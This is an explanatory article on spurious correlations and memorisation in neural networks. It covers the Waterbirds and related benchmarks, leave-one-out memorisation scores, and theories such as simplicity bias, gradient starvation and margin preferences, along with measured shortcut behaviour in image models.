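# Spurious correlations in deep learning and the memorisation of rare features

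## What spurious correlations and memorisation are

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs a label, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". It learns from a training set of photographs that people have already labelled correctly. Ducks and gulls mostly have water behind them in photographs, and woodpeckers mostly have trees. A network can therefore get most of the training labels right by using either the bird or the background, and networks often rely on the background. A network that does this can mislabel a duck photographed in a forest as a landbird.

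The shape of the bird is a *core feature*, meaning it determines the label. The background is a *spurious feature*. The label does not depend on it, since a duck in a forest is still a waterbird, but the network may use it anyway. The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a *spurious correlation*, an association that holds in the training data but is not causal and may fail elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and works on most of the training data, such as "water in the picture means waterbird".

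Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) formalise the same idea in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They write each input as *x* = Φ(*c*, *s*), where *c* is the core feature and *s* the spurious one. The label *y* is a function of *c* alone, so changing *s* changes the input but not its label. If *c* and *s* are correlated in the training data, however, *s* also predicts *y* there, and the labels don't indicate which feature determines them.

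Much of the research uses a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background. This creates four *groups*, each containing the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. These *majority examples* fit the spurious correlation. The 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land are *minority examples*, or exceptions, which break it.

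Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

The loss ℓ increases as the network gives the right label less probability. Every example has the same weight in the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have about 1% of the weight.

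Average accuracy has the same blind spot. Take 1,000 new pictures in the same proportions, with 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, and 25 of each bird on the wrong background. A network that looked only at the background would get 950 of them right. Its average accuracy would be 95%, and it would misclassify every single waterbird on land. A less extreme network might get 99% of the majority examples right and 60% of the exceptions, which averages out at 97%. For this reason researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The milder example is close to what happens in practice. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. (Their test set has as many birds of each kind on land as on water, so that the small groups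 are large enough to measure. They then weight the average back to the training proportions.)

A shortcut may not count as a fault if a model is judged by its average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that using the feature can improve predictions as long as the test data resemble the training data. The harm appears when the proportions of groups in the data change, or when someone measures the error on one group alone.

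### The leave-one-out score

The ResNet-50 classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet it misclassified 40% of new pictures from its worst group. What it had learned about the exceptions in the training set did not carry over well to similar new pictures.

*Memorisation* is the usual word for this. A network has memorised a training example when its prediction on that example is right only because the example was in the training set. Vitaly Feldman turned this into a definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured it on real networks. The score for example *i* is a difference between two probabilities:

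mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *i*, after training with *i*] − Pr[correct on *i*, after training without *i*]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the network's random starting weights.

Suppose the example is a picture of a duck in front of bamboo. Somebody trains 100 networks on the full training set, and 98 of them label the duck a waterbird. They then delete that picture, train another 100 networks, and find that only 30 get it right. The score is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, so most of the networks' success on this picture depends on having trained on it. For a gull over the sea, the two figures might be 1.00 and 0.99, a score of 0.01, because the training set contains hundreds of similar pictures with the same label. A sparrow mislabelled "waterbird" might score 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. The second figure in each pair comes from *held-out predictions*, which are predictions on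 an example by models that did not train on it. A score near zero usually means that networks can learn the label from the rest of the data, but it also occurs when they get the example wrong whether or not they trained on it.

Feldman and Zhang define the influence of one example on another as the change in accuracy on the second when the first is added to the training set. Memorisation is an example's influence on itself, and is also called *self-influence*. Some later work measures the change in the probability that the network gives to the correct label, rather than the change in accuracy.

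Computing the score directly from its definition requires many retrainings for each example. Feldman and Zhang estimated that a dataset of 50,000 images would need millions of training runs. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. With 2,000 networks, any given image was in the training set of about 1,400 and missing from that of about 600, so they could score every image using the same networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, and those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

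Memorisation in this sense is not always harmful. When Feldman and Zhang removed that 32% of images from the training set, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of images at random. Feldman attributes this to the long tail of unusual cases in real data. If the training set has only one picture of an unusual type of bobsled, memorising its label may be the only way for the model to classify another bobsled of that type correctly.

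### Memorising an example, its label or one of its features

The leave-one-out score measures memorisation of an example's *label*. A network can score close to 1 on the duck in the bamboo without storing enough information to redraw the picture. The clearest cases of storing a *whole example* come from language models that can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists exact memorisation in language models separately from label memorisation in classifiers.

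A network can also memorise a *single feature* of an example. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, consider a chest X-ray on which a hospital has accidentally left the patient's name, "JOHN". Suppose the name is a *unique feature*, meaning that it appears in only one training example. The network may associate the name with that patient's diagnosis, and then misdiagnose someone else whose scan also has "JOHN" on it.

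The leave-one-out score could easily miss this. If the X-ray is an easy case, networks might diagnose it correctly 97% of the time when trained on it and 95% when not, for a score of only 0.02, and still have learned the name. A high score, meanwhile, does not show which part of the image the network used. To test for a memorised feature, Hartley and colleagues insert it into other images and check whether the probability of the associated label goes up.

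### The four standard datasets

Most experiments on spurious correlations use some or all of the same four datasets. These have been in use for years, and *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) still uses all four.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
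| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Whether the person is male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither | A negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and has a negation word (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 1,003 toxic comments that mention "other religions" (0.4%) |

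CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The people who wrote them used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" unusually often in contradicting sentences, and these words are the dataset's spurious feature. CivilComments comes from the comment sections of online articles. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, marks which of eight identities, if any, each comment mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups. These overlap, because one comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. The count of 1,003 for the smallest group is from *Change is Hard* (2023).

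Some researchers use a coarser grouping of CivilComments that records only whether a comment mentions any identity. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that the smallest group in this version has 12,731 comments. A worst-group figure for CivilComments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which groups it covers.

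The four datasets also differ a good deal in how strong the correlation is, going by the counts in Idrissi and colleagues. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird 95% of the time in both classes. In CelebA, 94% of the blond people are women, but so are about half of the people who are not blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is only weak evidence about hair colour. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 16% of contradictions have such a word, so the shortcut doesn't help on most of the data. In CivilComments, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest.

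Given these numbers, it makes sense that *Change is Hard* counts Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation but puts MultiNLI and CivilComments under imbalance, where some features or labels are much scarcer than others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one such benchmark often do poorly on another, so success on Waterbirds alone is weak evidence that a remedy works.

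### From common to rare spurious features

Spurious features vary in how many examples of a class have them. Water backgrounds appear in 95% of the waterbird pictures, mentions of an identity in 58% of the toxic comments in CivilComments, and negation words in 16% of the contradictions in MultiNLI. *Rare features* appear in only a handful of training examples, and unique features, like the name on the X-ray, appear in only one. Yang and colleagues retell a case from earlier work on privacy, in which a face classifier's training set had an image of Tony Blair with a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

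How often a feature occurs is separate from how reliably it occurs with a label. A unique feature occurs in only one training example, so it always appears with the same label. The pink background had no exceptions, compared with 184 for the water background. This makes rare spurious features hard for the usual methods to handle. When no training example breaks the correlation, there is no minority group to give more weight to, and worst-group accuracy on the standard groups may still be high.

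Rare examples and rare features are also easy to confuse. The 56 waterbirds on land are rare examples, but land is a very common background in Waterbirds, and the shortcut that fails on these birds uses that common feature. A rare feature is also not necessarily spurious. The unusual shape of an uncommon duck species is a core feature, even if the training set has only one picture of it.

Memorisation and spurious correlations are related in two ways. First, the rare feature can itself be the spurious cue. The network memorises the pink background or the name, as experiments have shown it can after only one to three examples, and then applies it to new inputs. Second, when the spurious feature is common, memorisation can let the network keep relying on it. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that a network can use the background to classify most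 birds and fit the exceptions through *example-specific features*, details such as pixel noise that identify one training picture and carry no information about its class. The training loss then drops to almost zero, so further training does little to teach the network the shape of the bird. Consistent with this, they found higher self-influence in the minority groups of Waterbirds than in the majority groups. Errors on new pictures come from the network's reliance on the background, since the memorised noise does not recur there.

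## How training comes to favour a spurious feature

A network could bring the training loss on Waterbirds to zero using only the bird's shape, but ordinary training usually produces a network that also relies on the background. The cause is gradient descent, which is used to train almost all neural networks. It starts from small or zero weights and repeatedly moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A feature that lowers the loss quickly gets a large weight early, whether or not it determines the label.

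### The first gradient step

Logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per feature, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 and there are two features. The core feature *x*₁ has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature *x*₂ has size 5, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The classifier computes *ux*₁ + *vx*₂ and predicts the sign of the result. Its loss on one example is

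ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* = *y*(*ux*₁ + *vx*₂)

The quantity *m* is the *margin*. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence.

Both weights start at zero, so every example counts equally in the first step. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average of *y* times the feature. This average is 1 for the core feature and 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 for the spurious feature, so the spurious weight moves 4 times as far. The slope of the loss at zero halves each step, so with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, the weights become *u* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.2.

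The difference in the features' effects on the output is even larger, because the classifier multiplies each weight by its feature. The core feature contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the spurious feature contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1, 20 times as much. After one step, the classifier gets every majority example right and every exception wrong.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a more general version. Early in training, a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of examples that fit the correlation. The condition holds in the example because 5 × 0.8 = 4 exceeds 1, and it would hold for any α above 0.6. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), a network's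 early output depends almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature has a much lower noise-to-signal ratio than the core feature, even when the core feature predicts the label better.

The size of 5 stands for how much a feature changes the input. A background fills most of a photograph, so it changes more pixels than the shape of a beak does. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) checks this on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour correlates with the label. When the correlation is 90%, the two directions in which the images vary most mainly capture colour.

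Further training partly corrects the first step. The exceptions now have the largest errors, so they push the spurious weight down, and it peaks at about 0.4 after a dozen steps. After about 100 steps, the core weight is large enough for the classifier to get the exceptions right. The spurious weight settles near 0.22 rather than returning to zero. The core weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and it takes about a million steps before the core feature contributes 10 times as much as the spurious one. In this tiny problem, the shortcut causes errors on the exceptions only temporarily. Most explanations of shortcut learning add something to the problem that makes these errors persist.

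### Simplicity bias

Both features in the example need only one weight, but recognising a bird's shape takes a much more complicated function than recognising blue water. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. A "slab" feature has the classes in alternating bands, so five bands need four pieces.

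One theoretical result concerns a network with one hidden layer and *d* inputs, of which one is a linear feature, one is a three-band slab, and the rest are noise. Either feature alone determines the label. After a constant number of training steps, the network's weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly √*d*, and its test error is already close to zero. The proof uses the hinge loss, which drops to zero once an example's margin is large enough, so little loss remains to drive learning of the slab.

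Larger networks behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images had almost no effect on the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits disrupted them severely. The photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying them alone.

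In those images the digit and the vehicle always agreed, so the shortcut had no exceptions. Another experiment combined a linear feature that was only 95% predictive with slab features that were 100% predictive. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on test data, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. This data also had no clear exceptions like a waterbird on land, because the linear feature was close to zero on the noisy examples, so it was never strong evidence for the wrong label.

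The bias is not a fixed property of gradient descent. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports similar experiments with images that combine a digit and a photograph. Changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, could make the network favour either half of the image.

The amount of training data also affects which feature a network favours. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the training examples. A spurious rule that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47 bits of correction per example. If a perfect core rule takes 900 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total above about 1,900 examples. If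 the spurious rule is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 11,000.

In experiments on coloured digits, networks switched from using colour to using digit shape as the training set grew. More data can also hurt. When the images had watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks with enough data switched from digit shape to the watermarks.

### Gradient starvation

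In the two-weight example, the core weight gained 0.05 in the first step but only 0.018 in the eighth. By then the spurious feature had given the majority examples a large margin, and under the logistic loss an example with a large margin has a small gradient. The core weight took 100 steps to reach a value it would have reached in about 45 without the spurious feature.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a case where frequent features slowed the learning of less frequent ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, then gave it a general definition. Let *s*₁ be the strength of feature 1, and let *z*₂* be how strongly the network responds to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

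d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

Making the first feature stronger weakens the final response to the second. This has been proved for the case where the first feature is the stronger one and the two overlap slightly across the training examples.

The proof covers two classes and two features, in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. It also assumes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This penalty makes the effect permanent by stopping the weights from growing without limit, so the core weight can't slowly catch up over a million steps as it does in the two-weight example.

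Pezeshki and colleagues also showed that a small change in the data can make a network rely almost entirely on one feature. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in two curved clusters. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. They compare this to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to read the arrows gets every position right, which leaves the loss too low for the network to learn chess.

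To test the mechanism, they replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which limits how far the strong feature can increase the margins. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%. Their Colored-MNIST experiment is weaker evidence, because any method that minimises the training loss would use colour there, whether or not starvation occurred. They deliberately mislabelled 25% of the digits, so shape could predict the training labels only 75% of the time, while colour predicted them 80 to 90% of the time.

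### Geometric and statistical skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why ordinary training fails even on tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and test data. The spurious feature takes only two values, has its own input coordinate, and is independent of the core features within each class. The two-weight example is the simplest task of this kind.

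On data that a straight boundary can separate, logistic regression slowly approaches the *max-margin classifier*. This is the classifier whose weight vector has the smallest length, or *norm*, among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight example, the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature, since any such weight would lower the margin of the exceptions. A classifier can therefore end up with a spurious weight either because training stops before it reaches the max-margin classifier or because the max-margin classifier itself uses the spurious feature.

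Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the first problem to a *statistical skew*, meaning that majority examples far outnumber exceptions. They proved that the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and more slowly for stronger correlations. Their upper bound on this ratio is proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of majority examples. That factor is 0 with no correlation, 2.2 when *p* is 90% and 4.6 when *p* is 99%.

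To isolate the skew in neural networks, researchers built a dataset with equal numbers of majority examples and exceptions, then copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions 10 to 1. Copying examples does not change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the copied data relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and photographs.

The second problem comes from a *geometric skew*. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to core features alone, larger training sets needed weights with a larger norm, perhaps because they contain more hard examples. The few exceptions need only small weights. The cheapest way to fit everything is then to classify the majority by the spurious feature and use small core weights for the exceptions. If *r* is the norm that the exceptions need divided by the norm that the whole training set needs, the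 spurious weight *v* satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *v* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

for a spurious feature of size 1. With *r* = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. With *r* = 0.9, it is at most 0.11. The theorem takes the growth of the norm as given, and Nagarajan and colleagues offer no proof of why it happens. They did show that, on their easy tasks, linear classifiers stop relying on the spurious feature once both skews are absent.

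### The preference for large margins

Real inputs contain much more than a core feature and a spurious one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, took almost the same two features used in the worked example and added 298 coordinates of random noise. Their spurious feature had size 10 and matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only 10% of the test examples. A linear model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck.

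The noise changes which classifier has the largest margin. A large spurious feature needs only a small weight to classify the majority, so using it adds little to the norm. The model then misclassifies the exceptions, but it can correct them with weights on the noise. Each exception has its own random noise pattern, and weights formed by adding up these patterns raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of coordinates *d*. The margins of the other examples change only by about √*d*, because their noise is unrelated. This form of memorisation keeps the shortcut in place, as a later section explains.

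Puli and colleagues proved that the spurious feature contributes more to the max-margin classifier than the core feature does under three conditions:

- The *k* exceptions make up less than a tenth of the *n* training examples.
- There are enough noise coordinates, with *d* at least a constant times *k* log(3*n*).
- The spurious feature is large enough, with a size above a constant times √(*d*/*k*).

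Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples, although many earlier explanations attributed it to an excess of weights. The experiment used 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

A preference for equal margins would avoid the problem in this task. Puli and colleagues proved that a linear classifier with fewer weights than examples uses only the core feature if it has exactly the same margin on every training example. They tried several losses that discourage very large margins, including the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. On CelebA, the output penalty reached 81.4%, but ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate and weight decay reached 72.8%. Much of the earlier jump from 40.4% to 83.2% may therefore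 have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

### A two-layer network learning XOR

The margin theorem is about linear models, and the proof for simplicity bias covers only a few steps of a network's training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a nonlinear network over a much longer run, on data that include exceptions.

Each input in this model is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number, the spurious feature, equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers, trained together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from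 a batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network can't lower its loss by memorising particular examples.

Earlier work had shown that about *d* examples, times some power of log *d*, are enough for such a network to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that with the spurious feature present, and λ much smaller than 1/log *d*, the same amount of data leaves the network with almost 100% accuracy on majority examples and almost 0% on exceptions. Their proof divides training into phases:

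1. At the very start, each hidden unit's weight on the spurious feature comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. This takes about √(log *d*/*d*)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially for about log(log *d*)/η steps. The XOR weights can grow at a similar relative rate, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely by the spurious feature.
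3. For the rest of training, about log(*d*)/η steps, the majority examples have large margins and therefore small gradients. The spurious weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a factor that is exponential in the average margin.

The last phase is much like gradient starvation, this time in a network that is far from linear.

The outcome depends on how rare the exceptions are. If the fraction of exceptions, λ, stays constant as *d* grows, their gradient eventually cancels the majority's. The spurious weights stop growing when the average margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1, and the XOR weights can then catch up. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several hidden units learned XOR at around step 500, but others kept the spurious feature throughout.

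For this case, LaBonte and Muthukumar give a calculation for one idealised hidden unit rather than a full proof. If the unit's XOR weight starts at 0.01, cutting the exceptions from 10% to 1% of the data makes it take four to five times as long to overtake the spurious weight. Waterbirds, with 5% exceptions, seems closer to this case than to the theorem, which requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as inputs get larger.

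### Shortcuts as eigenfunctions of a kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) describes how training on one input affects the network's output on another. If a small training step on a picture of a duck at sea raises the "waterbird" score of a gull at sea by a lot, but that of a duck in a forest by very little, the kernel is large for the two sea pictures and small for the two duck pictures. In an extremely wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so mathematicians can use it to calculate what the network will learn and how fast.

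The calculation splits the network's output into *eigenfunctions*, which are patterns of outputs across all the inputs. Training adjusts each pattern independently of the others. Under squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηκ*t*), where κ is the pattern's *eigenvalue*, so patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. The two-weight example has two eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues of about 25.6 and 0.35. The first consists almost entirely of the spurious feature, with a weight of 0.99 against 0.16 for the core feature, and its error shrinks 73 times as fast as the second's.

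Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved that for linear networks on clustered data, directions that point towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In Waterbirds the pictures cluster by background, and the majority clusters are far larger than those of the exceptions, so the shortcut should have one of the top eigenvalues. The researchers also split the output of a small nonlinear network into eigenfunctions, and those with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background in Waterbirds and to face edges or the background in CelebA.

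A high speed explains why the network learns the shortcut early, but not why it still uses it at the end. For this, Lim and colleagues point to the spread of examples within each cluster. If the clusters are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster *k* has size

π*ₖ*‖μ*ₖ*‖ / (σ² + π*ₖ*‖μ*ₖ*‖²)

where π*ₖ* is the cluster's share of the data, μ*ₖ* is its centre and σ² is the average spread. With no spread, the share cancels out and large clusters have no advantage. With σ² = 1 and centres at distance 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05.

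The two-weight example behaves similarly. Under squared-error loss, its final spurious weight is zero. If both features are given random noise of up to 0.87 in either direction, the core feature still always has the right sign, but its size varies. Squared error penalises any output that differs from +1 or −1, and mixing in the spurious feature reduces that variation. In the best linear fit, the core feature now contributes 0.59 to the output and the spurious feature 0.32, and the fit misclassifies about 24% of the exceptions.

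The evidence from large networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured how well labels line up with the top eigenfunctions of a ResNet-18 image network, and found that shortcut labels lined up better on average than the true labels. On Waterbirds under the usual cross-entropy loss, however, the average gap was 0.015, smaller than the spread of 0.045 over five runs. The gap was much clearer on coloured digits with a small two-layer network, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they also chose the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, which makes it less surprising that those labels were easy for the network.

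### Where the explanations conflict

Puli and colleagues found that equal margins remove the shortcut, but Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty on large outputs gets stronger, a linear network approaches the squared-error solution, which can still use the shortcut. The difference seems to come from the data. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, so it can produce equal margins by itself, whereas in Lim and colleagues' task every direction has some spread, so the core coordinate can't do this. Photographs of birds surely look more like the second case, which would explain why penalties on large margins help on Waterbirds without solving the problem.

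Puli and colleagues also criticise the other accounts. They argue that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later, or how it chooses between two linear features. They show that a key assumption in the theory of gradient starvation fails on their linear task, even though the output penalty from that theory works there. They object to the geometric skew account because a positive spurious weight need not cause errors, and they give an example with 100% test accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues had already concluded that there is no single mechanism, even in the simplest tasks.

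Studies also disagree on whether networks learn the core feature at all. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the complex features completely. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that a two-layer network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious feature matched it 99% of the time. The difference is probably due to exceptions, the examples where the two features don't match. Shah and colleagues had no clear exceptions in their data, so the shortcut alone could bring the loss close to zero. Qiu and colleagues had 1% exceptions and a constant supply of new examples, so the loss stayed up until the network learned the core feature. The network still took longer to learn it than it would have without the spurious feature, and the delay increased sharply once the correlation passed a certain strength.

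Qiu and colleagues also found a case in which the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Both features were "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one input at a time, with each step making the next one easier. The network learned them together even though the core feature was twice as long. This matters for remedies that find the exceptions by stopping training early, since they assume that the network has learned only the shortcut by then.

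Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in the Waterbirds dataset by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. Early on, it learned the true labels faster than it learned to classify by background alone. The order of learning doesn't determine which feature a network ends up relying on. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes ResNets that learn colour first but later rely more on shape.

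Much of the theory also assumes that training starts from zero or random weights, but in practice people often start from a network already trained on millions of photographs. Lim and colleagues tested the difference on pictures of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on colour, while one first trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the animal itself.

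## Shortcut decisions measured in image and language models

The core feature and the spurious feature are separate numbers in the theory, but they appear together in a photograph, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers can separate their effects in several ways. They can change the spurious feature and leave the core feature alone, for instance by pasting a duck onto a forest background. They can delete the core feature and test how well the model does with what remains. They can make the two features point to different answers, or they can train a second model on data without the correlation and compare the two models.

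### Backgrounds and texture

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and put them on other backgrounds. Networks classified images better than chance from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of images whose objects they could classify correctly.

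Texture is another common shortcut. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's and 22% of a ResNet-50's matched the shape. Every picture contained both features, so missing information can't explain the network's preference for texture.

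Results on backgrounds are mixed for more recent models. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) compared a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with three large pretrained models that had no training on the task. CLIP matches images to text descriptions, SAM 3 finds and outlines objects that a user names, and Qwen3-VL answers questions about images. The comparison used Waterbirds and Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. Spawrious has six versions, which differ in how they pair breeds with backgrounds in training and in testing.

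| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious, worst group (range over six versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 93.6% | 74.9% | 34.5–89.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained without the exceptions | 68.4% | 33.4% | – |
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% | 79.6–92.4% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% | 51.2–64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% | 72.8–85.7% |

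The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in whether the training set included the 240 birds on the "wrong" background. Removing them cut worst-group accuracy by more than half. CLIP's result on Waterbirds is harder to interpret. Its average of 60% is not far above guessing, so it may not have learned which species count as waterbirds. It did much better on dogs, which are common in internet photographs. Qwen3-VL's score dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background.

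Backgrounds also affect whether a model detects an object. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find in an image. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) replaced the backgrounds of photographs containing a single object with other natural scenes. Across five detectors, the number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, while false detections fell by between 33% and 61%. The detectors mostly failed to propose a box for the object, and rarely mislabelled it.

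### Hospital and positioning cues in chest X-rays

In medical imaging, the spurious feature often reflects where or how the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the frame.

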